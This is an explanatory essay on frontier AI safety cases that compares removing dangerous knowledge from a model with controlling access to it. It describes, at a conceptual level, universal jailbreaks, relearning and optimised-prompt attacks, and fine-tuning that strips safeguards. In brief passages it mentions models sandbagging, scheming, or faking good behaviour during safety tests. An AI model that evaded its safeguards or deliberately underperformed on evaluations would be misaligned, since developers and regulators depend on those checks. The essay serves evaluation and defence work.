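# Removing dangerous knowledge or controlling access to it: the evidence each offers a safety case

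## Safety cases and the two ways to keep a dangerous ability from misusers

A safety case is a document that argues, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites write safety cases, which a regulator must approve before licensing them to build or operate. Since about 2024, researchers, government institutes and a few AI companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day.

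One danger that such a safety case may have to cover is misuse, in which someone who wants to do great harm gets a model's help. A developer can respond with one of two main arguments. It can argue that the model is unable to help, for instance because the developer removed the relevant knowledge. Or it can admit that the model is able to help and argue that safeguards keep the help from the wrong people. These arguments need different evidence because the first is about the model and the second is about everything around it.

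### The four parts of a safety case

Safety cases grew out of industrial accidents. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recount that energy, petrochemical and transport companies once showed that a plant was safe by following prescribed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. A safety case makes the company responsible for doing so, because reviewers treat the system as unsafe until they see a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator then decides.

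Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough". In their sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the risk becomes unacceptable once the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million a year. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, down to claims that somebody can check. Evidence is whatever supports those smallest claims, such as test scores, expert judgements or a report from outside testers. The scope lists the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the model, whether they reach it through the developer's servers or download it, and how much it may change before the argument no longer holds. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, and for further training that uses about a tenth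 of the original computing power. Beyond that, the developer must write a new safety case.

A figure like one in ten million looks more exact than the science behind it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose a qualitative threshold in *Safety case template for frontier AI* because they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical one for frontier AI.

The scope of a safety case is easy to get wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. The reviewers could not establish whether the company had used the document in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as a research exercise. They also found that the top-level claim was very broad, while the argument for it seemed to cover only harm from misaligned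 models.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think it does, and that critics say safety cases give a false sense of assurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name and the basic idea but neglected that, in older industries, a safety case accompanies a system throughout its life. This criticism applies especially to a model that its developer cannot recall.

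### One model, two claims

A general-purpose model might help a novice make a biological weapon. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The worry is uplift, which here means how much the model increases this person's chance or speed of causing harm, compared with other available means such as textbooks, search engines and rival models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the word most often has a broader meaning, any change in human performance due to AI, and warns that mixing the two senses leaves readers unsure what an "uplift study" measured.

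For this model the developer could make either of these claims:

- **The inability claim:** even with no other safeguard in place, the model cannot give a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon.
- **The access claim:** the model could give that help, but novices cannot obtain it at a cost they would pay.

The distinction goes back to *Safety Cases* (2024), which illustrates it with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe wherever it lies if the robber is an infant, but if the robber is in jail, it is safe only for as long as the jail holds. Goemans and colleagues call arguments like the jail example "control" arguments. The access claim is the control argument for misuse, where the person trying to get past the safeguards is a customer.

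*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, points out that a threshold of this sort requires someone to decide which weapons count and how much help is "meaningful", and that these decisions take an enormous amount of work on how an attack might go.

A model may be unable to help a misuser because it is too weak in general, or because it is a strong model that lacks the particular knowledge needed. Early safety arguments relied on weakness. In 2024 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that capability tests were therefore a sufficient argument. For biological weapons, this argument soon became hard to make. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collects developers' statements from 2025. Anthropic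 said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly assist people with a basic scientific background in making or using such weapons, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. A developer in that position can no longer argue that its model is too weak, and has to either remove the dangerous knowledge from a strong model or control access to it.

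### Taking the knowledge out

Knowledge removal can happen before or after the model learns. In filtering, which happens before, the developer searches the training text for hazardous material and drops it. O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. The first stage kept every document that contained fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious terms, which was over 90% of the total. A small classifier then screened the rest for documents to drop. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power that training needed. In their strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word list caught, over 8% of the total, presumably including much harmless biology.

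In unlearning, the developer takes a model that already has hazardous knowledge and trains it further to delete that knowledge. One method scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text while holding its processing of ordinary text steady. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes another option, in which the developer steers the hazardous knowledge into a small set of the model's parameters during training and removes those parameters before release. One training run then yields two models, and the developer can keep the intact one for trusted users.

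The DeepMind paper proposes what it calls a gold standard for how thorough removal must be to support an inability claim: restoring the ability should cost about as much as creating it in a model that never had it. This standard is useful because nobody can inspect a model and see directly what it knows, but anyone with the weights and some money can try to restore an ability and measure the cost. The paper adds that researchers dispute whether current unlearning methods remove knowledge at all, and that even a partial increase in the cost of restoring it lowers the risk, especially where outsiders have no access to the weights.

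Removal, however thorough, is also limited because it changes only what the model has stored. A user can still give the model a document or connect it to a search engine. The inability claim is about a task, so missing knowledge supports it only to the extent that the novice cannot supply that knowledge from another source.

### Standing guard over the model

An access gate leaves the ability in the model and controls who gets which outputs. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* uses the broader term "misuse safeguards" for technical measures that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Following a novice's request through the hypothetical system that Clymer and colleagues describe shows how such measures work.

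The novice first needs an account, and an identity check makes it hard to open another if the developer closes the first. An input classifier, a separate model that detects harmful requests, checks each question and can reject it. Questions that get through go to the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. If the main model answers anyway, an output classifier checks the question and answer together and can still block the answer. The system logs each blocked attempt. A user who keeps trying faces a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in severe cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Every 24 hours, the developer retrains the models on newly discovered tricks.

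The layers compensate for each other's weaknesses. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which an output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it, and an input classifier can catch attempts to fool the output classifier.

Refusal training changes a model's weights, as removal does, but leaves the dangerous knowledge in them. The DeepMind paper cites evidence that such training puts only a shallow wrapper around abilities the model already has. A developer who relies on refusals is therefore making an access claim, regardless of how the model answers questions about pathogens.

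The usual way past these layers is a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a forbidden answer out of a guarded model. A jailbreak is universal if one technique works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Clymer and colleagues use a strict definition, in which a universal jailbreak is a mechanical rewriting of the request that is trivial for a human to carry out and makes the model answer as if it had no restrictions. Universal jailbreaks matter so much because a person planning a weapon has many questions. If each jailbreak worked only once, the attacker would have to search for a new one for every question, but a universal jailbreak takes a single search, which somebody else may already have done and posted online.

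The access claim is about how much effort and risk it takes to get past the controls. It can be true even if a patient expert could get through, provided that novices would give up or get caught first.

### Why it matters who runs the model

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests to those servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are freely available for download. People can then use and modify the model without the developer's oversight.

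Controlling access to a model depends on hosting it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards, and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this for a downloaded copy. The classifiers are separate programs, so whoever runs the copy can leave them out without having to break them, as Maiwald and colleagues observe. Removal, by contrast, changes the weights themselves, so it carries over to every copy. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason to act before training, since no downstream user can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. Someone might still teach the model the capability afresh, and developers need to test how much effort that would take.

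Releasing the weights also changes whom the protections must withstand. The novice probably cannot retrain a large model but, as Tse and colleagues stress, does not have to, because a skilled team can strip the protections once and publish the result for anyone to download. An inability claim about an open-weight model must therefore hold against the most capable person who might tamper with it and share the result. Hosted models face a similar problem when somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, but the host can patch the vulnerability. Clymer and colleagues rely on this in their argument, in which the developer commits to bringing a rising risk back down within a month. A developer cannot do the same once the weights are public, and Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for an open model needs more foresight from the start.

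The line between hosted models and models with published weights is not perfectly sharp. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model on their servers, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override its guardrails. Thieves could also copy the weights, so every claim about controlled access is partly a claim about computer security. And a developer can release a model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its servers, and published the weights last. A developer can rest its safety case on access controls during the hosted stages, but once the weights are published, the case has to rest on what the model cannot do.

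A host can use both methods. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining them by filtering the model, then letting only trusted users connect it to a database of the sensitive material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) favours such layers because each single safeguard has limitations.

### Four tests

Developers and their critics rely mainly on four kinds of test.

A **capability evaluation** measures what a model can do when testers try to bring out its best performance. Testers can't ethically check whether an amateur can build a weapon, so they use stand-ins, including practical exercises, in which people attempt a hard task with the model's help, and proxy benchmarks, which are sets of harmless questions on which a model's score should track its hazardous knowledge.

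A **relearning attack** tests whether knowledge has actually been removed from a model. The tester trains the model further to bring the knowledge back, and records how much data, computing power and skill this takes.

In **red teaming**, a developer tests its access controls by paying or otherwise rewarding people for defeating them under set conditions and reporting what they achieve. In Clymer and colleagues' design, each red team member works through a list of harmful requests, and the results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. Members need not be employees. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later version of Anthropic's system, the testers included AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI.

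A **bug bounty** pays outsiders who find and report a way past a safeguard. It can run for as long as the model is in service, so it can reveal attacks that nobody had thought of at launch. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

Each test should be judged by what it shows and by who can check the result. Any competent laboratory can repeat a relearning attack on published weights. When a red team fails to break a hosted gate, the developer learns how that version of the gate held up against those testers in the weeks they had, but outsiders often have to take the developer's word for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

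## How the two arguments are built and where each can fail

Goemans and colleagues wrote a worked template for the inability claim, with cyberattacks as the danger. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for the access claim and left the exact danger open. Neither template describes a real model. They are useful because they state their premises explicitly, so a critic can point to the one that fails. Safety engineers call a reason why a premise might fail a "defeater".

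### From a feared attack to a test score

Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that deploying a model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can check this claim directly, so they replace it in four steps with claims about test scores.

The developer first lists risk models, each naming an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in the computers that support a country's power supply. This person knows little or nothing about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The AI model counts as dangerous if it raises the non-expert to the level of an apprentice, someone with one to three years of professional security experience. The developer can concentrate on the easiest attacks, assuming that a model too weak for those is too weak for the rest. This step fails if the list omits an attack. Governments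 keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may need their help to draw up the list.

No list can include attacks that nobody has invented yet. For these, the developer promises to monitor how people use the model, to revise the safety case when something new turns up, and to take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters. The harm may arrive faster than the response, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model or pull it from the market. The developer can also take the model offline only if it hosts the model. So even an argument about what a model cannot do depends partly on controlling access to it.

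The second step is to choose proxy tasks, which are safe to run and whose scores should track the real ability. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. Each set has a pass mark, which the developer ideally sets by watching how non-experts and apprentices perform without the model. This step fails if scores do not track real ability. Volunteers in an experiment may lack a criminal's motivation. A developer in a hurry to launch may choose exercises that its model happens to be bad at. Skills may also combine in ways that separate scores do not capture.

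Third, the developer chooses the test settings. A person can work through the exercises by chatting with the model, or the model can work as an agent with software tools, with or without hints from a human supervisor. The developer has to test every setting the attacker could arrange. If the attacker has some technical skill, testing only chat is not enough, because an agent built on the model could be more capable than the attacker working by chat.

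Finally, the developer reports that the model scored below the pass mark in every setting and argues that the scores reflect its full ability. This argument can fail if the testers did not try hard enough. Modest effort may be enough against unsophisticated attackers, but for the most capable ones Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep revising prompts, tools and training until scores stop improving. Even then, an attacker may know an unpublished technique, or a state may train the model on its own secret collection of software weaknesses. To allow for both, they propose setting the pass mark low enough to leave room for some unexpected improvement. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of this, and considered it less relevant to a safety case about misuse alone.

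Several of these steps also require the developer to claim that a list is complete. For instance, the developer must have thought of every relevant feature of the proxy tasks and every reason why a test might understate the model's ability. Goemans and colleagues leave both as assumptions without evidence. In their conclusion, they call uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for safety cases in frontier AI.

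The inability argument is strongest when a model scores far below the threshold, because the conclusion can then hold even if the test is a mediocre proxy and the threshold is slightly misplaced. Either error could overturn the conclusion when the score is just below the threshold. In its post about the template, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the AI Security Institute writes that confidence should decrease as test results approach the threshold.

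### The tree of claims around a guarded model

Clymer and colleagues begin where the inability argument has already failed. The developer's own tests have confirmed that the model, without safeguards, gives meaningful help towards some large-scale harm. The top claim, C0, is that with safeguards the model does not raise the expected harm above a threshold T. Three claims support it:

- **C1:** the only way the model could push risk above T is by helping novices along one particular path to harm, Y.
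- **C2:** if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own policies, the risk from path Y stays below T.
- **C3:** the safeguards do stay in place, and keep working, for as long as the model is in service.

The only evidence for C1 is an expert assessment of the capability evaluations. The rest of the case depends on C1, because the red team tests only path Y. One overlooked path would invalidate C1, as would a model that gives significant help to experts as well as novices. C1 is itself an inability claim, since it lists what the model cannot do. This matches the AI Security Institute's prediction that arguments from safeguards will usually still rely on some claims about inability. For example, the institute says the developer will have to argue that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

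Clymer and colleagues also make that claim, further down the tree. They have to show that the model behaves in tests as it will in service. Writing in 2025, they offer as part of their evidence that the model cannot cause large-scale harm autonomously, and that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to establish both points again for each stronger model, using the same kind of capability evaluation that an inability argument needs.

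Most of the detail is in C2, which has three parts: the developer corrects the deployment within a month of seeing risk rise towards T, the tests give a cautious upper estimate of risk a month ahead, and that estimate is currently below T. The estimate comes from the red team's attempts on its list of harmful requests. The red-teaming is informative only if, in several respects, it resembles the real situation or is harder on the safeguards.

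The requests have to represent what misusers would ask. Experts vouch for this, but when there are many routes to harm, no set of requests is likely to cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest including tasks that are especially easy or especially close to innocent uses, reasoning that someone who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the others either.

The safeguards in the exercise must be no stronger than those in service. Both are patched daily, and the only difference is that in the exercise the developer also patches whenever a tester has had three requests answered. Clymer and colleagues justify the extra patches with an expert judgement that a novice would not benefit from more than three answers a day. This premise would fail if a novice found a jailbreak, collected dozens of answers before the next patch and used them over the following months.

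The testers must be at least as able as real misusers. The developer claims that individual red team members are more competent on average than individual novices, have comparable resources and have good reason to try. To support this claim, the developer hires people with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them large sums for success, makes sure they own no shares in the company, and gives them at least as much information as a novice would have. The claim could still fail if the testers are bored or loyal to the client. A more serious problem is that novices can use jailbreaks that far more skilled strangers have published. Clymer and colleagues respond by keeping the red team at work after launch and letting its members search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as a misuser would.

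A second red team measures how hard it is to get around account bans, because testers looking for jailbreaks would have less time to search if they kept losing their accounts. Testers can't break the law, so experts have to estimate how much illegal methods would help. If they underestimate this, bans will seem harder for a misuser to get around than they are. A calculation then converts the hours that testers spent into an estimate of risk, using further assumptions.

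The one-month response also has limits. In a simulation Clymer and colleagues ran with example numbers, a sudden universal jailbreak took three months to push risk above T, which left the developer enough time to react. A month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open question. The response also depends on the developer being willing to restrict a product people pay for. Goemans and colleagues found the same weakness in their emergency measure.

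C3 has little support given how much depends on it. The evidence is the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. *Safety Cases* makes secure weights a precondition for every argument of this type. Clymer and colleagues make no separate claim about security. Theft of the weights would defeat C3, and C2 would no longer apply, since it covers only the period when the safeguards are in place. The developer could also defeat C3 by loosening a classifier after complaints that it blocks too many harmless requests.

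### Two searches that must come up empty

Both arguments rest on a claim that something does not exist. The inability argument requires that there be no way to draw the dangerous ability out of the model. The access argument requires that there be no way past the safeguards with the time, effort and money a novice would spend. Testers can refute either claim with one success, but no number of failed attempts proves it. *Safety Cases* gives the two arguments the same list of supporting claims, including the claim that the red team can compete with real adversaries at finding strategies. The arguments differ in how far testers can bound the search.

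Testers looking for a hidden ability have the model itself, so they can switch off its refusals and train it directly on the proxy task, using examples of humans doing the task well. *Safety Cases* calls this the current gold standard for inability arguments, but adds that researchers do not understand well when it works. For example, the model might be able to do the task in a way that the human examples do not show, or the testers might have too few examples.

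*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also says that testers have no clear point at which to stop, because there will always be some way to improve a model's performance. It cites researchers who raised a model's performance on a security benchmark by up to 20 times with techniques such as letting it use tools and reason step by step. Testers could put in more effort than any attacker would, but the paper describes this as probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. It leaves open how much effort they should put in.

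In practice, the bound comes from a margin of safety. Testers give the model easier versions of the dangerous task to find out how easy the task must be before the model succeeds. If the model can do only the very easiest versions, an undiscovered trick would have to improve it enormously before it could do the dangerous task. *Safety Cases* gives the example of GPT-2, a weak language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever anyone does with it.

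The search for a way past the safeguards looks easier to bound because the claim specifies a limit on the misuser's money and time. Testers can stop once they have clearly spent more than a novice could. But that limit applies to each misuser, while the search for jailbreaks is a collective effort by people who enjoy breaking safeguards or hope to sell the results.

Testers also know less about where to look. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that researchers wrote over 9,000 papers in a decade on making image classifiers robust, yet anyone who can see inside such a program can still easily find images that fool it. The paper adds that it is unclear how researchers would even check whether a text model had become robust, because finding text that fools it is a hard search problem. A red team that finds nothing may therefore have faced a strong safeguard or used a weak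 search method. The paper suggests compensating by giving the red team advantages that real attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version with looser settings.

The access claim does have one advantage in that its estimate only has to be right for roughly the next month, since the developer can respond within that time. An inability claim about published weights has to hold for as long as copies exist.

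### Whether removed knowledge amounts to inability

A strong model whose developer has removed its knowledge of pathogens does not fit neatly into either template. The developer would like to say that the model is unable to help, but a critic could reply that the developer has only suppressed the ability. If the critic is right, removal is another safeguard, and the developer has to defend it as one.

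The main sources mostly classify removal as the critic does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* divides safety cases for misuse into "inability" cases, which rest on capability evaluations, and "control" cases (called "red teamed" in its summary), which rest on attempts to defeat the developer's protections. It lists capability suppression among those protections, along with monitoring and access restrictions. It also says that capability evaluations should use models without such suppression, so testers would examine the model as it was before unlearning.

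*Safety Cases* likewise classes both filtering and unlearning as control. It calls for the developer to keep checking whether the model has relearned the dangerous facts, and to erase them again if it has. Clymer and colleagues add that the developer can no longer make an inability case once tests show that the model without safeguards gives meaningful help. This rule appears to settle the matter, because if unlearning is a safeguard, the model without safeguards still has the knowledge and the inability case fails.

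The same sources also support the developer, because their definitions of inability concern what a model can do now, whatever its history. *Safety Cases* defines an inability argument as a claim that a system is too weak to be dangerous even if its developer published it and lifted every restriction. The system must also fail the proxy tasks after testers have trained it to do them. An unlearned model that met these conditions would satisfy the definition. Clymer and colleagues define a model without safeguards as one trained to answer all requests, but such a model would give a novice little help if it knew nothing about pathogens. An appendix to their paper distinguishes between measures that keep users away from a capability and measures that shape the model so that it lacks the harmful knowledge.

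The critic's reading is especially hard to apply to filtering, because a filtered model has no earlier, more knowledgeable version that the developer then restrained. *Safety Cases* rates the strength of arguments from filtering and unlearning as weak to moderate at most, because many ways of evading control, such as persuading people to help, require no particular facts. That reason concerns an AI system that works against its developers. It has limited bearing on misuse, since a novice who wants a weapon does need particular facts.

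The two sides disagree about what testers should undo before they test. Both would undo refusal training and switch off the classifiers. To undo unlearning, testers have to retrain the model, which might take almost no training or almost as much as teaching the knowledge from scratch. If it takes almost as much, which is the gold standard in Google DeepMind's paper, it makes little sense to call the ability suppressed, because any model that had never learned it could be described the same way. If it takes almost none, anyone who holds the weights effectively has the ability. So unlearning can support an inability claim in principle, but a low score on a test of the unlearned model is not enough to prove it, and the developer has to show that restoring the knowledge takes a lot of training.

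Relearning experiments have to show where actual methods fall on this range. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues described existing unlearning methods as fragile and the effectiveness of filtering as an open question, because dangerous knowledge often also has harmless uses.

The protection that removal provides also depends on who holds the weights. If a company hosts a partly unlearned model and lets nobody retrain it, users lose an easy way to recover the knowledge. The removal then works as one more layer of access control, and the developer should present it that way. Once the weights are public, imperfect removal protects only to the extent that restoring the knowledge is difficult.

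Even thorough removal supports a weaker inability argument than general weakness does, because two parts of the usual argument may no longer hold. Goemans and colleagues test the easiest attacks and assume that a model that fails at those will fail at harder ones. That is reasonable for a weak model, but a strong model with a gap in its knowledge might fail an elementary question about a pathogen and still be excellent at planning experiments or troubleshooting a failed one. The margin of safety may also disappear, because a strong model may do well on easier, harmless tasks similar to the dangerous one. A developer who relies on removal therefore has to test the whole area of missing knowledge and use the difficulty of relearning it as the margin.

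### Which changes end which claim

A developer writes a safety case for a model in particular circumstances, which can change. The table shows how several kinds of change affect each claim.

| Change | Inability claim | Access claim |
|---|---|---|
| New tools or prompting methods | Fails if the improvement is larger than the margin | Holds while the gate holds, but every answer that gets through may be worth more |
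| Customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers | Fails if the training restores or adds the ability | Fails if the training wears down refusals and the other layers miss the result |
| Someone steals or publishes the weights | Holds if testers allowed for retraining by the new holders | Fails at once |
| A new universal jailbreak | Holds if testers used a version that answers every request | Fails if the developer does not respond in time |
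| Misusers split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts | Holds if the model lacks the ability in any form | Fails if the safeguards judge each part separately |
| Other steps towards the harm become easier | May fail, because less help is now enough | May fail, because fewer answers are now enough |

Fine-tuning threatens both claims and is hard for a host to police. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that fine-tuning even on data that look harmless can remove a model's safeguards, and that attackers can disguise harmful data. The host can decline to offer fine-tuning, or it can inspect the data customers submit, but the paper says inspection will probably be harder here than for ordinary requests because there are many more ways to attack.

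A model can also change without an attacker. *Safety Cases* describes a hypothetical model that keeps learning in service and, after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors, works out weapon-making steps it did not know before. The developer can guard against this by continuing to test the model after release, but testing helps only if the weights are secure and the developer can still withdraw the model. Otherwise, the developer has to forecast how much the model might improve and show a comfortable safety margin.

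Theft is more complicated when the developer keeps a complete version for trusted users alongside a public one without the dangerous ability. The developer then needs an inability claim for the public version and an access claim for the complete one. A thief who could choose would take the complete version, and the inability claim would still be true of the public version but irrelevant to the theft.

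## Capability evaluations as proof that a model cannot do a task

A developer can support the claim that a model cannot do a task with roughly three grades of evidence. The easiest test to run is a proxy benchmark, usually a multiple-choice exam. Open-ended and agentic tasks are more demanding, because the model has to write out a solution or complete work with software tools. The hardest test to run is a trial in which some people attempt a practical task with the model's help and others attempt it without. Evidence closer to the real danger is harder to collect, so most published results on knowledge removal come from the exams.

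### Multiple-choice exams

The usual test for biology is WMDP-Bio, part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Subject experts wrote the questions, each with four options, so a model that guesses at random scores 25%. If a model scores close to 25% after its developer has filtered its training data or applied unlearning, the natural interpretation is that it lacks the knowledge.

A model can score well above the 25% expected from guessing without having the knowledge, though. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option, which requires no biology, gets 46% of WMDP-Bio right. They trained their own models only until the unfiltered one reached 50%, so picking the longest option would have scored almost as well.

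They therefore made two stricter versions of the exam. For the first, they showed three other language models the options without the question and dropped the questions that those models could still guess. The second is a fill-in test, in which the model never sees the options side by side, so picking the longest one no longer works. The testers measure the probability the model assigns to each option as an answer to the question, adjust it for length, and mark the model right if the correct option scores highest. The filtered models scored at chance level on this test.

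Multiple-choice scores can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) reviews twelve unlearning methods and finds that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates their success because it does not measure the model's free-form answers. Unlearning might impair a model's ability to choose the correct option while leaving much of its ability to explain the subject. This is the more dangerous error in a safety case, because someone misusing the model would ask for the explanation.

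A low score on a well-made exam shows that the model cannot recall the tested facts in the tested format. The model may still be able to produce them in another format, or use them when somebody else supplies them. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when given a passage containing the answer.

### Tests that supply the answers

Testers who suspect that a model retains supposedly unlearned knowledge can try to draw it out with further training or specially constructed prompts. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, asked whether the knowledge that emerges was already in the model or was introduced by the test. Their experiments covered three small open-weight models, two common unlearning methods and three kinds of test: further training, optimised prompts and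 a measure of memorisation.

One experiment on further training used 2,000 multiple-choice questions adapted from a benchmark about 200 made-up authors. A model was trained on 100, 200 or 500 of them. The model was older than the benchmark, so it could not have known anything about these people, but its accuracy rose on unseen questions about people who were not in the training questions. It had evidently learned something about how the questions were written. When a tester trains an unlearned model on harmless questions and its score on hazardous ones jumps, some of the jump may therefore come from learning how the questions are written rather than from hazardous knowledge.

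An optimised prompt is a string of text, found by a search program, that makes a model more likely to answer a question placed after it. Earlier researchers had used a string of 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) to raise an unlearned model's score on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues calculated how much information the string would need to supply those correct answers itself. Specifying one of four options takes 2 bits, so the correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions take roughly 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, so in principle it could contain all of those answers.

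They then tested whether a string can supply a model with answers. They trained a copy of a small model on the exam until it overfitted to the questions, searched for a string that worked on this copy, and placed that string in front of the questions they gave to the original model. The original's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although nobody had trained it on the exam.

The format of the answer mattered even more. Under an attack with an optimised prompt, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 53.9% when testers checked which letter the model preferred, but 26.3% when the model had to write an answer. The memorisation measure was just as sensitive to format. One unlearning method appeared to reduce memorisation when the model had to produce a letter but increase it when the model had to produce text.

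Feng and colleagues propose that testers put as little new information into the model as possible and test it in the forms in which people will use it. This would mean limiting and disclosing how much information an attack may inject, and reporting results in several formats side by side. Testers would conclude that unlearning has failed if the model can still reproduce a supposedly forgotten text from a very short prompt, but would not conclude that it has succeeded if the model cannot. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they tried few unlearning methods and used only academic benchmarks, which is enough to show that the flaws exist but not how often they have distorted published results.

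If testers recover hazardous knowledge from a model, a developer could use these findings to argue that the testers caused the result themselves. That argument is reasonable if the testers needed the hazardous answers to build their attack, because a novice does not have them. It is much weaker if the testers used only harmless text that anyone can download.

### How much knowledge filtering removes

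According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), the traditional gold standard for judging unlearning is a comparison with a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material. This costs too much for large models, so researchers use proxies instead. Researchers who study filtering do make the comparison, because they train one model on the full data and another on the filtered data.

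Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small classifier to score every training document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that it had as many training examples as the unfiltered set. On multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark, a medium-sized model scored 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it (each ±0.4 points). Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because filtering removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance.

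Filtering at the chosen threshold caused no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or natural science. Filtering too aggressively mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. The mathematics results were noisy throughout.

This is good evidence that filtering can cheaply reduce hazardous knowledge, but it falls far short of supporting an inability claim. After filtering, the model kept two thirds of its margin over chance. That margin was small to begin with, since both models scored far below the 46% that always choosing the longest option achieves on the biology questions. Chen and colleagues left it to future work to measure how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore with fine-tuning or prompting.

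A developer has to test the finished model, however accurate the filter looks. In one of Chen and colleagues' failed attempts, the classifier that did best on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on all the data, so they added it as a second stage after one that needed less. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without any filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

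Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, obtained much larger effects by filtering individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology. Their free-form answers to medical questions were mostly useless, including one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

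Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to filter a frontier model. But the largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as the models O'Brien and colleagues filtered, and the trend might not continue. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that larger models learn more from each example, so even a little hazardous text that the filter misses could teach a dangerous ability. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer sets a stricter threshold and accepts losing more harmless text, but they tested this only on small models.

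The factor of 7,000 also measures how well a model predicts text, which resembles a dangerous task even less than an exam does. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to confine dangerous knowledge to modules that a developer can switch off, has the same problem. In its summary of the work, Anthropic acknowledges that the evaluations measured text prediction rather than performance on real tasks, and that nobody had tested the method at frontier scale. It adds that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor switchable modules can separate them cleanly.

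### Longer tasks and assisted novices

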